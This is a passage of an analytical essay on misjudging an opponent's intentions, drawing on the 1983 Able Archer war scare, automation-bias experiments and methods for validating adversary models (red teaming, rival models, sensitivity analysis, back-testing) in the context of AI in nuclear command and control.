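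In May the analysts listed several activities that had coincided, including a large naval exercise, an unprecedented series of missile launches and pressure on the air corridors to Berlin. They concluded that each had a military or political purpose "sufficient to explain it". Explaining each sign separately can dismiss almost any amount of evidence. Suppose an analyst sees a 10 per cent chance that Soviet leaders fear an attack, and five signs that are each twice as likely if they do. One sign raises the probability to 18 per cent, a change he might reasonably dismiss. If he dismisses all five this way, his estimate stays at 10 per cent, but five independent signs together multiply the odds by 32 and raise the probability to 78 per cent. The real signs were probably not independent, because a single campaign to intimidate the West could have produced several of them, so the right figure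 would lie between 18 and 78 per cent.

The analysts also argued that Moscow could not have expected an attack because it had raised the readiness of only selected air units during Able Archer 83. The Board found that they had apparently assumed normal readiness in units they had no information about. If American intelligence would have noticed a raised alert in a given unit only 30 per cent of the time, hearing nothing has a likelihood ratio of 0.7 and should barely change the estimate of whether that unit was on alert. The suspension of Soviet flights had also not stood out, because it overlapped with a national holiday.

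In August the analysts expected that if the Soviet Union were preparing for war, it would make the large logistical and economic preparations its doctrine required. They were confident they would detect these preparations, and had found none. Yet they acknowledged in the same document that American warning methods were designed for the last month or two before a war, and that they had less confidence in warning over longer periods. They attributed some new high-level Warsaw Pact command posts to a one-time exercise, but the posts were still operating long after the exercise ended.

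Robert McFarlane, President Reagan's national security adviser, found it hard to believe that Soviet leaders could fear an American nuclear strike, because he knew the idea was preposterous. This is a very natural form of mirror-imaging. McFarlane had excellent evidence about American intentions, but Soviet leaders lacked it and had little reason to trust American assurances.

Some people in the system had doubts, but these had trouble reaching the top. Deep in the May estimate, the analysts conceded that Soviet fear of an attack was "conceivable" and that they had inadequate information about the leadership's state of mind. In June the CIA director, William Casey, sent Reagan a memorandum in which his warning staff took the fear more seriously. Casey pointed out that some Soviet measures were expensive: the armed forces had stopped helping with the harvest, and factories were switching from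 tractors to tanks. A government is less likely to bear such costs merely to support propaganda. Some officials were upset because the other agencies had not agreed to the memorandum, and the August estimate repeated May's conclusion in almost the same words. The senior officer for warning objected to the draft, but procedure did not allow him to comment in the estimate itself, so he wrote separately to its drafter.

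A reader of the final text could not tell how much doubt the analysts had. Suppose they thought there was a 20 per cent chance that Soviet leaders were really afraid, and a commander would have toned down a provocative exercise if he had thought the chance was above 10 per cent. If the analysts told him only that Soviet leaders were not afraid, he would go ahead with the exercise unchanged.

The original judgement also persisted after the evidence for it had weakened. By 1988 analysts had accepted the reports about VRYAN, but they wrote this in a tightly restricted annex. That December a more widely read estimate repeated the earlier doubts. The Board used the British term "perseveration" for letting early judgements influence later ones even after new evidence has arrived.

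The Board's verdict on the estimates can be challenged. In 1989 the chairman of the National Intelligence Council, the body responsible for such estimates, wrote that "the failing here was not grave". Miles later found no sign that Warsaw Pact leaders thought an attack was imminent, which supports the analysts on one important point. The Board also had information that nobody had in 1984, and it chose to treat the unusual Soviet activity as a pattern even though some of it might have had harmless explanations. Its criticism of the analysts' confidence is more convincing than its own account of Soviet fears. Analysts who admit they know little about a leadership's thinking could defend an 80 per cent estimate, but hardly one close to certainty.

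### Counting evidence twice

The analysts of 1984 probably gave the warning signs too little weight. A staff can also give a sign too much weight if the same report arrives by two routes. Suppose an officer starts with a prior probability of attack of one in 10,000 and receives a report with a likelihood ratio of 50. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack rise from 1:9,999 to 50:9,999, a probability of about 0.5 per cent.

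The staff includes the report in the morning summary and raises its estimate of the danger to 0.5 per cent. In the afternoon, someone enters that figure as the prior in a program that combines intelligence. The original report is still in the program's database, so the program multiplies the odds by 50 again. The odds are now 2,500 to 9,999, and the officer reads that the probability of an attack is 20 per cent. A third round would raise it to 93 per cent without any new evidence.

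The second likelihood ratio in this example is wrong, although the arithmetic is correct. The ratio should measure how much the item adds for someone who already knows about the first report, so for a copy of that report it should be 1.

Reports are harder to combine when one may be a copy of another. Suppose the probability of an attack is initially 1 in 10,000, and two agencies report the same sign, which each would report independently in half of all attacks and in 1 per cent of ordinary periods. If the reports are known to be independent, together they raise the probability of an attack to 20 per cent. If there is a one in ten chance that the second agency is repeating the first, they raise it to only about 2.5 per cent. So an officer needs to know where a report came from almost as much as what is in it. The KGB's practice of leaving out sources removed that information, and a language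 model that rewrites several reports in fresh wording could remove it too.

Sources that seem separate may also have a common controller. The FBI told the Board that in some double-agent operations, American agencies had supplied material that Soviet readers could have taken as a sign of plans for a pre-emptive attack. If several such agents passed on similar material, Moscow would have seen agreement between separate sources, although the similarity came from a single American policy on what to hand over.

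### When each side reacts to the other

An opponent's reaction can also lead to double counting. One side raises its alert level, the other responds by raising its own, and the first side's analysts report this as new evidence of hostility.

A simple model shows how far such a process can go. Side A raises its alert by an amount s. Side B raises its own by a fraction g of that, or gs. A responds to B with the same fraction, which adds g²s, and so on. A's total rise is

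s + g²s + g⁴s + … = s / (1 − g²)

At g = 0.5, the total rise is 1.3 times the initial rise. At 0.9 it is 5.3 times, and at 1 it grows without limit. If the two sides respond by different fractions, the product of those fractions replaces g², so restraint by one side is enough to limit the growth. With fractions of 0.9 and 0.1, the total is only 1.1 times the initial rise. When Perroots advised against raising American readiness during Able Archer 83, he in effect set the American fraction close to zero. The Board calls the decision fortunate but ill-informed, because he did not know how worried the Soviet side might be.

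Overestimating how far the opponent has raised its alert level can make a spiral worse. Suppose each side would match 70 per cent of a real rise in the other's alert. The total rise would then be about twice the initial one. If each side also overestimates the other's rises by 30 per cent, the effective fraction becomes 0.91 and the total is 5.8 times the initial rise. Real alert levels move in steps and have a maximum, and leaders can pause or telephone each other, so the model can help identify what makes a spiral worse but cannot forecast how one would end.

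The economist Thomas Schelling described a similar process in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In his example, a householder with a gun meets an armed burglar. Both might prefer that the burglar leave, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, and knows that the other may be thinking the same about him. A small temptation to strike first can therefore grow through what each side expects the other to do, whereas in the alert model it grows through what each side sees the other do.

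The political scientist Robert Jervis explained in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) why people may not notice their own part in this. They tend to see an opponent's behaviour as more planned and hostile than it is, and to assume that their own peaceful intentions are obvious. Restraint may calm a frightened opponent but encourage one who is planning an attack, so Jervis did not conclude that it is always best. The best value of g therefore depends on which kind of opponent a leader faces, and either kind may raise its alert.

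To tell whether an opponent is responding to its own side's moves, a staff would at least need to know which of the opponent's moves came after them. Many American officials told the Board that they could not match secret US activity with Soviet activity that might have been a response to it. Most people described Able Archer to the Board as simply a command exercise and clearly unthreatening. But the Board was also told that some American aircraft had taxied out of their hangars carrying realistic dummy warheads.

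The next table combines these errors, using invented figures. It assumes that the opponent would respond to a higher alert the same way whether or not he planned to attack.

| What happens | Odds multiplied by | Probability of attack the staff reports |
|---|---|---|
| The staff starts from its prior | – | 0.01% |
| A report arrives that should multiply the odds by 5, but the staff reads hostility into the forces involved | 50 | 0.5% |
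| The staff counts the report again | 50 | 20% |
| The staff raises its alert, the opponent follows, and analysts count this as a new sign | 10 | 71% |

The correct probability after the report is 0.05 per cent, and it stays there because the later steps add no new information about what the opponent intends.

### What people do with a machine's advice

The officer who reads "71 per cent" might still reject it. Automation bias means relying on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion means rejecting such advice without good reason. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2025) warns that a recommendation whose reasoning is hidden can bias a decision-maker towards acting.

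*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on this in a security setting. About 9,000 adults in nine countries looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent for those with a little more background and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Harder pictures raised the rate by 3.5 percentage points, and a statement that the AI had undergone extensive testing raised it by 1.7. These figures include people who changed a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much the advice influenced people, and only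 indirectly how often it misled them.

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public from the earlier sample, of similar age, who had attended university. The main comparison used the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could see the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of these rounds, and the public in 9.0 per cent. These figures appear to include rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, and after adjusting for differences such as skill at the task, the rates were 8.3 per cent for the cadets (95 per cent confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1) and 18.2 per cent for the public (15.0 to 21.3).

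Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that algorithm aversion was far more common than automation bias. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high. The cadets' total of 516 rounds is about what one would expect if it covered every easier round with AI advice. It would then include rounds in which cadets had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's first answer.

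It is uncertain how much of this applies to a trained warning officer. The cadets were about 22 years old and had not yet served as officers. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that their training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The comparison also does not prove that training caused the difference between the cadets and the public, because the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and more of the cadets were studying science or engineering. In the practice rounds, the public scored 52 per cent, barely better than guessing.

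The task also differs from judging an opponent, because a participant could check the shape of a wing against a guide, while an officer has no guide to a foreign leader's intentions. The experiment covered only cases in which people followed wrong advice, so it offers no evidence about an officer who does nothing because the machine has raised no alarm. Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when they read that the adviser had been extensively tested, but this made little difference to the public. The cadets' response is sensible if the description is true. A nuclear system could be described as extensively tested because it had tracked missiles well, and officers might then also trust its untested estimate of hostile intent.

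Experience might also make officers too trusting. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. Putting several people in charge may help less than it seems. Johnson, in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines*, cites research in which people made less effort when they shared a task with a machine, much as they do when they share work with other people. If three officers each followed wrong advice 8.3 per cent of the time and erred independently, all three would follow it in about one case in 1,750. But officers who look at the same display and expect each other to check it do not err independently.

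US Army investigators found that automation bias contributed to Patriot missile crews firing on friendly aircraft in 2003, according to Johnson, but American command posts did not trust their false display of Soviet missiles in June 1980. Johnson also cites evidence that people trained on automation bias make fewer errors of some kinds. The closest experiment to the nuclear case is in *AI-nuclear integration*, a summary of an undergraduate thesis that put survey participants in a situation like Petrov's, with advice from an AI system. It reports evidence of automation bias, but the participants were not warning officers making a real decision.

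### The case for an explicit model

People misjudge opponents even without computers. In survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (Slovic, Peterson and colleagues, 2026) found that several psychological biases increased support for nuclear strikes. One is psychic numbing, in which people care less about each victim as the number of victims grows. People also sometimes reject correct output from a machine. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew overrode it under extreme stress.

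Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found a similar tendency in an online fact-checking experiment. Participants gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated the accuracy of their own judgement. The task was unrelated to war, but McFarlane's certainty that no Soviet leader could fear an American attack suggests that senior officials can be overconfident too.

A written model could correct several of the errors described here without predicting what the opponent will do. A program could label each report with its original source and count it only once. It could keep an explanation judged 20 per cent likely on the screen after the analysts have settled on the one judged 80 per cent likely. It could also display a side's own alerts and exercises next to the opponent's, which American officials were unable to do in 1983. McDonnell and colleagues add that AI might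 give leaders more time to decide and help them de-escalate a crisis.

An explicit model can still be wrong, as VRYAN was in its central premise. Writing an assumption down helps only if someone who doubts it can see it and has the authority to change it. Soviet officers in London who doubted the threat kept sending alarming reports.

People may also check less once a machine gives them an answer. In the fact-checking experiment, participants made less effort when the AI's prediction was confident. Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend letting the AI decide the cases where it is confident and giving people the uncertain cases along with its predictions. This works for fact-checking because researchers can measure how often the AI is right when it is confident, which they cannot do for predictions of nuclear war.

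## Testing with red teams and rival models

Nobody can score predictions of nuclear war, but there are other ways to examine a model of the opponent. The US Department of Defense's general rules for testing models, *DoD Modeling and Simulation Verification, Validation, and Accreditation* (Instruction 5000.61, 2024), apply throughout the department, including Strategic Command. An office must verify and validate a model throughout its life and accredit it, which means officially certifying that it is acceptable for a specific purpose.

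### What the official standards require

Accreditation covers one intended use, so a new use needs a new examination. The KGB built VRYAN to track the balance of power and then used it to warn of an attack. A similar rule would have required someone to examine whether a worsening balance makes an attack more likely.

The instruction makes the Defense Intelligence Agency the final validation authority for foreign "forces and capabilities". It has no separate rule for human behaviour and does not mention intentions. The agency's authority clearly covers the range of a foreign missile, but less clearly covers a foreign president's willingness to fire one.

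Validators compare a model with a "referent", which the instruction defines as a codified body of knowledge about the thing being modelled. This could be years of flight-test data for a missile, but for a foreign leader it would probably be a set of intelligence assessments. If the modellers built the model from those same assessments, a match between the two shows only that they copied the assessments correctly.

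The instruction also recommends assessing a model's maturity, partly from its history of use, but a model of a nuclear opponent could be in use for thirty years without any event that might prove it wrong. Offices must also document each model's assumptions and limitations and their possible effects on the intended use, which is more useful because reviewers can dispute them. The instruction's definition of a model is broad enough to include an index or a set of payoffs. It is harder to say whether a general-purpose language model qualifies, since nobody built it to represent a particular opponent.

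The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, have looked more closely at human behaviour. *Methodological Issues and Approaches*, a 1998 panel report, said that a general-purpose model of human thinking was still a long way off and recommended tailoring models to their users' needs. *Behavioral Modeling and Simulation*, written by another panel ten years later, covers models of individuals, organisations and societies. It found "no widely accepted definitions and methods for validation" of such models.

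The later panel distinguished models for understanding from models for action. A forecast of a hurricane's landfall supports action only if it arrives in time for an evacuation and is accurate enough for people to take it seriously. An action model must also include the available choices, including doing nothing. The panel warned against pursuing realism for its own sake, because a model with enough realistic detail becomes as hard to interpret as the world itself. VRYAN, which had 40,000 elements, was probably already that hard to interpret.

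### Plausibility, structure and prediction

People who call a behavioural model "validated" may mean quite different things.

| Property | How to test it | What a good result shows about a nuclear opponent |
|---|---|---|
| Expert plausibility | Specialists judge whether the modelled behaviour is believable | The model agrees with what specialists already think |
| Soundness of structure | Reviewers check that the model counts each report once, follows Bayes' rule and responds to evidence in the right direction | The reasoning is consistent, though its premises may be false |
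| Predictive accuracy | Analysts record forecasts in advance and compare them with events | The model predicts his routine behaviour, but perhaps not a decision to launch |

Plausibility is the easiest kind of validation to obtain and the weakest. Structural soundness can also be established, and it deserves more attention than it gets, because a staff can check whether its software counts the same report twice without knowing anything about how the opponent thinks.

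Models can attain predictive accuracy only for lesser events, such as whether the opponent will protest against an exercise, disperse his bombers or test a missile next month. Analysts can check these forecasts against what happens, and good ones are useful. But two models that agree about every protest and missile test may disagree completely about what he would do if he expected to lose power.

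The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) similarly finds that direct evidence about nuclear risk in general is scarce, and that analysts often have only expert judgement, with its biases, to rely on. The committee doubted that estimates of the overall risk were useful for policy, but thought risk analysis could help compare options.

*Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), the second volume from the National Academies committee, lists methods that American agencies described to the committee. Strategic Command's include war games and an assessment of the "risk of strategic deterrence failure", which uses an adversary decision calculus and intelligence. One of the committee's principles of good practice is that outsiders should be able to inspect and independently review an analysis and its assumptions.

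### Experts who play the opponent

In the most familiar form of red teaming, specialists play the enemy. The organisers choose a scenario and brief the Red players on the opponent's forces, doctrine and aims. The Blue players represent their own side and make a move. Red responds freely, and umpires or a computer decide what happens. Afterwards Red explains its choices. To test an adversary model as well as a plan, the organisers have to write down the model's forecast before each Red move and compare it with what Red does.

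In *Seven Reflections of a Red Commander*, Sullivan (2024) describes commanding the enemy side, Red, in nine American war games over five years, with players from military and civilian intelligence agencies. In his opening example, Blue assembles its largest seaborne assault force since 1945. Red's missiles cripple the amphibious ships far from the beaches, and the army transports can't land troops without a working port, so the plan fails.

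Such a result shows that a plan is vulnerable, but is weaker evidence of what the opponent would choose to do. Sullivan quotes General John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, on another game, in which a red team that had studied the United States for 20 years "just ran rings around us" because it knew Blue so well. Sullivan adds that Red players usually get far more practice at these games than Blue players, and a real opponent may have less practice than either.

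A game can also expose errors in a staff's model of its own leader. Falcone found no case in which a president had played himself, but Sullivan describes one. Exercise Ivy League in 1982 simulated a rapid Soviet nuclear attack, first with a stand-in president and then, according to Sullivan, with Ronald Reagan. Reagan refused to board the airborne command post and insisted on managing the crisis from the White House, which overturned the plans for keeping the government running. His staff could have asked him beforehand what he would do, but no staff can rely on a foreign leader's answer to that question.

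Sullivan also cites three conditions for red teaming from Micah Zenko, who writes on the subject. The people under test must accept that they may have a weakness, recruit the best Red players they can find, and let Red report its findings truthfully. The organisers of Millennium Challenge 2002 broke the last condition when they restarted the game and constrained the red team.

### DARPA's RAID experiments

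The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran the most informative public comparison of software and people at predicting an enemy. Its Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID) programme ran from 2004 to 2008 and dealt with infantry fighting insurgents in a city. The software combined several methods, including a game-theoretic part that, according to *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (2015), assumed each side tries to achieve its own objectives as fully as possible.

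Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, report two experiments from 2005. The same Blue commander played each scenario twice, several days apart, once with four experienced staff officers and once with the software. Five experienced war gamers controlled 20 small insurgent teams and did not know whether the commander was using the staff or the software. Every 15 minutes the commander received new predictions covering the next half-hour.

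The commander scored higher with the software than with the staff in 11 of 18 pairs of games. If the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to the software about 24 per cent of the time. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with the software and 72.3 with the staff, a difference with a statistical significance of 81 per cent, well below the usual 95. Overall, the results are stronger evidence that the software was about as good as the staff than that it was superior.

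The software did much better at predicting where the insurgents would move, with an average error about half the staff's. It also identified demoralised enemy teams 10 to 15 minutes sooner. In one game it labelled a team on the flank "cowardly", the commander left that flank exposed, and the team never attacked. But the organisers had assigned emotions to certain teams and told the players to act them out, so the software may have been responding to acted emotions, like the classifier trained on war films.

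In these games both sides also knew the position, strength and movement of every team. Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*, describe harder games in which the Blue side began with information on only about a fifth to a quarter of the enemy. They drew circles around the estimated enemy positions and measured the radius needed to contain half of the real positions. For 60 per cent of the software's estimates, this radius was 76 metres or less, compared with 115 metres for the staff. The measure leaves out the worse half of each estimate, as Kott and Milks acknowledge.

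Kott and Milks compared the software with people because a program's error depends partly on how cunning the enemy is. A program that looks excellent against a clumsy opponent can look useless against a clever one. They therefore call a program valid if its error is likely to be no greater than that of an accepted standard, such as human experts. They also found very few real battles with reliable records of what the enemy had been doing.

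This approach still requires someone to know the truth. In RAID, the simulator recorded where every insurgent was, but no such record exists for an opponent's nuclear intentions, so analysts could measure only whether the program and the experts agree. Outperforming the experts may also be too low a standard. If the experts put the chance of an attack at 2 per cent, the program puts it at 5 and the right figure is 30, the program is more accurate than the experts but still 25 percentage points too low.

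### Attacking the assumptions

Reviewers can also red-team an assessment on paper. They list every assumption behind the conclusion, including unstated ones. For each, they ask what evidence they would expect to see if the assumption were false, and whether anyone has looked for it. They then replace the assumption with the most plausible alternative and work out the conclusion again. If the conclusion changes, the assumption should appear next to it in the text the decision-maker reads.

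The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board did much of this with the American estimates of 1984. It found that analysts had assumed normal readiness in Soviet units they knew nothing about. This finding is a good example of the method, since the Board needed no new intelligence and only had to ask what the claim depended on. But the Board reported in February 1990, more than five years after the estimates and too late to affect how the United States handled the war scare.

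This kind of review works on any model whose assumptions people can read, such as RAND's rules. A reviewer of a language model has to infer its assumptions from its behaviour.

### Misleading and unfamiliar inputs

Testers can look for these hidden assumptions by changing a system's inputs. They run ordinary cases and record the output, then run the cases again after altering something an opponent could control or adding conditions the developers never considered. They must decide in advance what a good response would be. If the change is irrelevant, the output should stay the same. Touchent's experiment, in which a change of language altered how often a model launched, was in effect a test of this kind. If the case is unlike anything in the training data, the system should report less confidence.

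RAID included a small test of deception. In the 2005 games, the Red players attempted nine feints. The software spotted four and the staff three, a difference that Ownby and Kott say is not statistically significant. With so few cases, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the software's detection rate runs from about 14 to 79 per cent. It is more worrying that both missed most of the feints even though they could see the position of every enemy team, because a nuclear warning staff sees far less.

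Ownby and Kott report how many feints each side found but not how often it mistook a genuine move for a feint. Tests of deception should report both, because the value of a warning depends on both. Suppose the Red players also made 90 genuine moves. If the software had wrongly flagged four of them, a feint warning would have a likelihood ratio of 10 and be quite useful, but if it had flagged 40, the ratio would be 1 and the warning would be worthless.

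A system that passes because its estimate of hostile intent never changes, however much false evidence the testers supply, may be resistant to deception or may be ignoring evidence altogether. To tell which, testers also need some cases in which the estimate should change.

### When the red team shares the assumption

The main weakness of red teaming is that players, reviewers and testers often come from the same institutions as the people who built the model. Sullivan's Red players came from intelligence agencies, so they were well informed but probably knew the opponent through the same assessments as everyone else. In the experiments that Kott and Milks describe, five or six retired officers played the insurgents, and RAID's developers used the same simulator to study enemy tactics. The software may therefore have become good at predicting how retired officers play insurgents rather than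 how real insurgents behave.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that a model's central premise is wrong, and three reviewers judge it independently. Each would notice a wrong premise half the time, and none would object to a correct one. At least one reviewer would then catch a wrong premise 87.5 per cent of the time, so if none objects, the chance that the premise is wrong falls from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent.

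Now suppose that, if the premise is wrong, there is a 60 per cent chance that all three reviewers learned it in the same training and would never question it. If they raise no objections, the chance that the premise is wrong falls only to about 22 per cent. With a hundred reviewers from the same background, it would still be about 20 per cent. Adding one reviewer from a different background to the original three could help more than adding 97 from the same background.

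Such people include historians of the other country, allied officials and defectors. In 1990 the Board wanted the National Security Council to oversee a reassessment of how well American intelligence understood Soviet decision-making, and to use the opening of Eastern Europe to interview Soviet and East Bloc officials about the war scare. The National Academies' 2024 list of methods includes discussions with adversaries. All these sources have faults, but their errors are less likely to be the same as the staff's own. A defector's knowledge goes out of date, and a serving official may lie or not know what his leader would do.

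### Rival models

If reviewers can't tell which premise is right, they can build a model on each, as RAND did for Soviet leaders with its alternative Ivans. The modellers write two or more accounts of the opponent that fit the known facts, run them all on the same situation, and compare the actions they support. If every model supports the same action, the staff can act without settling which model is true. If the models disagree, the staff should look for an observation that would distinguish between them.

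The National Academies' panel on behavioural models describes cases in which several models explain the same phenomenon and the available evidence can't reliably rule any of them out. The panel also calls point predictions misleading, and possibly damaging, when the outcome is inherently uncertain.

To remedy the 1984 estimates, the Board wanted analysts to present rival interpretations together. They would state each major interpretation in full and give it two weights, the probability that it is correct and the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it. The Board called this a comparative risk assessment. The next table applies it to the Board's three interpretations of Soviet behaviour, using invented figures.

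| Interpretation | Probability | Loss if wrongly rejected | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up | 50% | 5 | 2.5 |
| A Kremlin power struggle, or an excuse for a poor economy | 35% | 5 | 1.75 |
| Genuine fear of an American first strike | 15% | 1,000 | 150 |

Here 5 is the loss from modifying a military exercise, which would be unnecessary if the Soviet leaders were not afraid. The 1,000 is the expected loss if they are afraid and the exercise goes ahead unchanged.

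Let p be the probability that the opponent fears an attack. If modifying the exercise removes the whole danger, it pays when

p × 1,000 > 5, or p > 0.5 per cent

At a probability of 15 per cent, leaving the exercise alone has an expected loss of 150, thirty times the loss from modifying it. An analyst who puts the probability at 2 per cent and a colleague who puts it at 60 disagree about the Soviet leadership, but with these losses both should advise the commander to modify the exercise.

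The Board rejected "competitive analyses", in which rival teams argue for their own interpretations, and compared them to a debating society in which institutions try to outdo each other. The concern is reasonable, because an advocate has an incentive to exaggerate. But analysts who are convinced that the talk of war is propaganda may write a weak account of the alternative, that the fear is genuine, and give it a probability of 1 per cent. It seems better for someone who finds an interpretation plausible to write it up and for others to assign its probability.

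### Which assumptions change the decision

The figures of 5 and 1,000 are also guesses, and the second contains its own adversary model because it depends on what a frightened leader would do. Sensitivity analysis means varying a model's inputs to see how much the output changes. The National Academies' panel recommends it partly to find tipping points, where a small change in an input produces a large change in the output.

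| Assumption about the modified exercise | Modification pays if the probability of fear is above |
|---|---|
| It costs 5 and removes the whole danger | 0.5% |
| It costs 50 and removes the whole danger | 5% |
| It costs 5 and removes a tenth of the danger | 5% |
| It costs 50 and removes a tenth of the danger | 50% |
| It costs 5 and removes the whole danger, but there is a 2% chance that restraint invites an attack with a loss of 1,000 | 2.5% |

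With the probability of fear at 15 per cent, no single change in the table reverses the advice, but a higher cost and a less effective modification together do. Analysts who vary one assumption at a time would miss this.

The last row adds an opponent the Board left off its list, who is not afraid and is looking for an opportunity to attack. With the original cost, the advice changes only if the chance that restraint invites an attack exceeds 14.5 per cent. The commander needs to know which danger is larger, but doesn't need an exact probability for either. Sensitivity analysis alone could not have raised the possibility of such an opponent, because it varies only the assumptions already included.

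Analysts can also use rival interpretations to decide which evidence is worth collecting. Suppose they learn that Soviet forces have secretly raised their readiness. They judge the chance of this to be 10 per cent if the talk of war is propaganda, 20 per cent if it comes from a power struggle and 60 per cent if the fear is real. By Bayes' rule, the probability of genuine fear rises from 15 to 43 per cent, making it the most likely interpretation.

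### Current proposals

Proposals for testing AI in nuclear systems often concern whether the software works as designed and whether people remain in control. Both checks are necessary, but VRYAN might have passed them without anyone discovering its false premise.

In *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical*, published by the US non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative in September 2026, Isabelle Williams calls on every nuclear-armed state to conduct new fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. She defines fail-safe reviews as comprehensive, independent and periodic reviews that make nuclear and related systems as safe as possible from accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use.

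Williams is concerned about more than faulty software. She writes that AI could influence how leaders interpret warnings and judge an adversary's intentions, and that human control may mean little if leaders depend on AI assessments. "Inadvertent use" can reasonably include a war that begins because one side misread the other. The reviews could therefore test adversary models if their mandate covers intelligence assessments and the reviewers include people who know the opponent. A team of engineers and security specialists would be well qualified to find a flaw like the faulty chip of 1980, but much less likely to question VRYAN's premise.

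Williams also warns that earlier reviews may have assumed that technologies can be adequately tested and validated, and that AI may make this assumption false. The assumption was false long before AI for predictions of an opponent's decision to start a nuclear war. A review limited to AI components would miss the same assumption in a threshold or a paper index.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) sorts possible uses by risk. It summarises a workshop of 30 specialists, who knew of no agreed American guidance or metrics for assessing AI in these systems. They considered AI most useful where the stakes are low, the metrics are clear and real data are available. They classed the analysis and prediction of an adversary's behaviour, for which real data are scarcest, as a risky use.

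This identifies the right problem, but the federation's recommendations mostly address other ones. It recommends metrics that emphasise human control, technical requirements to support that control, and critical-thinking training for people who work with AI. An operator who thinks critically may question a forecast, which helps, but none of the five recommendations is to test the forecast's assumptions about the opponent.

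Two of the recommendations could nevertheless contribute to one. The federation proposes talks with other nuclear powers about AI in command systems, which might correct some beliefs about the other side's warning and decision procedures. It also wants governments to check, before adopting AI, whether a change in doctrine or organisation or a simpler technology would bring similar benefits at lower risk. If the aim is more time for a decision, for example, a government could compare a faster AI assessment with an agreement to keep missile submarines away from each other's coasts. Testing both options against several models of the opponent would show which one depends less on having guessed him correctly.

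## Testing against past crises and false alarms

Analysts back-test a model by running it on a past crisis, using only the information available at the time, and comparing its output with what happened. This checks the model against a known outcome, whereas reviewers can argue for years about whether an assumption is plausible.

### How a back-test works

The analysts freeze the model so that nobody can adjust a weight after seeing a result. They then choose a date and remove all information that arrived later. For example, a test of the American estimates of 1984 could use what Washington knew by that year. According to the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, Washington knew that a Soviet general had interpreted one of President Carter's nuclear directives as preparation for a pre-emptive strike, and that Kryuchkov had told senior KGB officers to work to prevent a surprise attack.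 The test would have to leave out the later reports that the Board also used.

Next, the model has to give a probability for a specific event by a specific date. Nobody can score a forecast that tension will rise, but anyone can score a 70 per cent chance that the opponent will disperse his bombers within 14 days. The usual measure is the Brier score. If p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, one forecast scores

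(p − y)²

and the model's score is the average over all cases. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always says 50 per cent scores 0.25. Suppose an opponent disperses his bombers in two of ten crises. A model that gave 70 per cent in those two and 10 per cent in the other eight scores (2 × 0.09 + 8 × 0.01) / 10, or 0.026.

That score means little without a simple baseline. This opponent disperses his bombers in a fifth of crises, so a constant forecast of 20 per cent would score 0.16, and the model does much better than that. An alarmist model that predicted 60 per cent every time would score 0.32, worse than both the baseline and a constant forecast of 50 per cent.

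The Brier score is a poor guide when the event never occurs in the test. If none of 100 crises led to a nuclear attack, a program that always gives a probability of zero gets a perfect score of 0, even though it would never warn of an attack. An analyst who always says 1 per cent scores slightly worse, at 0.0001. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) make the related objection in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* that Brier scores put too much weight on questions about common events.

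### The available record

Political scientists have two large collections of cases. The International Crisis Behavior (ICB) data cover hundreds of crises since 1918, and the Militarized Interstate Dispute (MID) data cover more than 2,000 disputes since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used force against another. The MID data also include a hostility scale, which Jensen and colleagues adapted for the answers in their nuclear benchmark by splitting both the threat and the use of force into conventional and nuclear.

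Both collections are useful for testing forecasts of threats, mobilisation and conventional fighting, but most of the cases involve no nuclear weapons, and researchers coded them knowing how they ended. ICB defines a crisis partly by what leaders perceived, including a threat to basic values and limited time to respond. Coders therefore have to infer what leaders believed, often before the archives open, so testing a model against their coding partly means comparing it with another model of the opponent.

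The collections also contain only situations that became crises or disputes. A warning system has to work in ordinary weeks too, and the declassified false alarms are a better test of that. The correct answer is known because no attack was under way in any of them. If the sensor data survive, these cases can show how often a system would have raised a false warning, but not whether it would have detected a real attack.

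The most valuable cases are the few crises in which archives later revealed what the opponent had decided. The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is probably the best of them.

### Cuba in 1962

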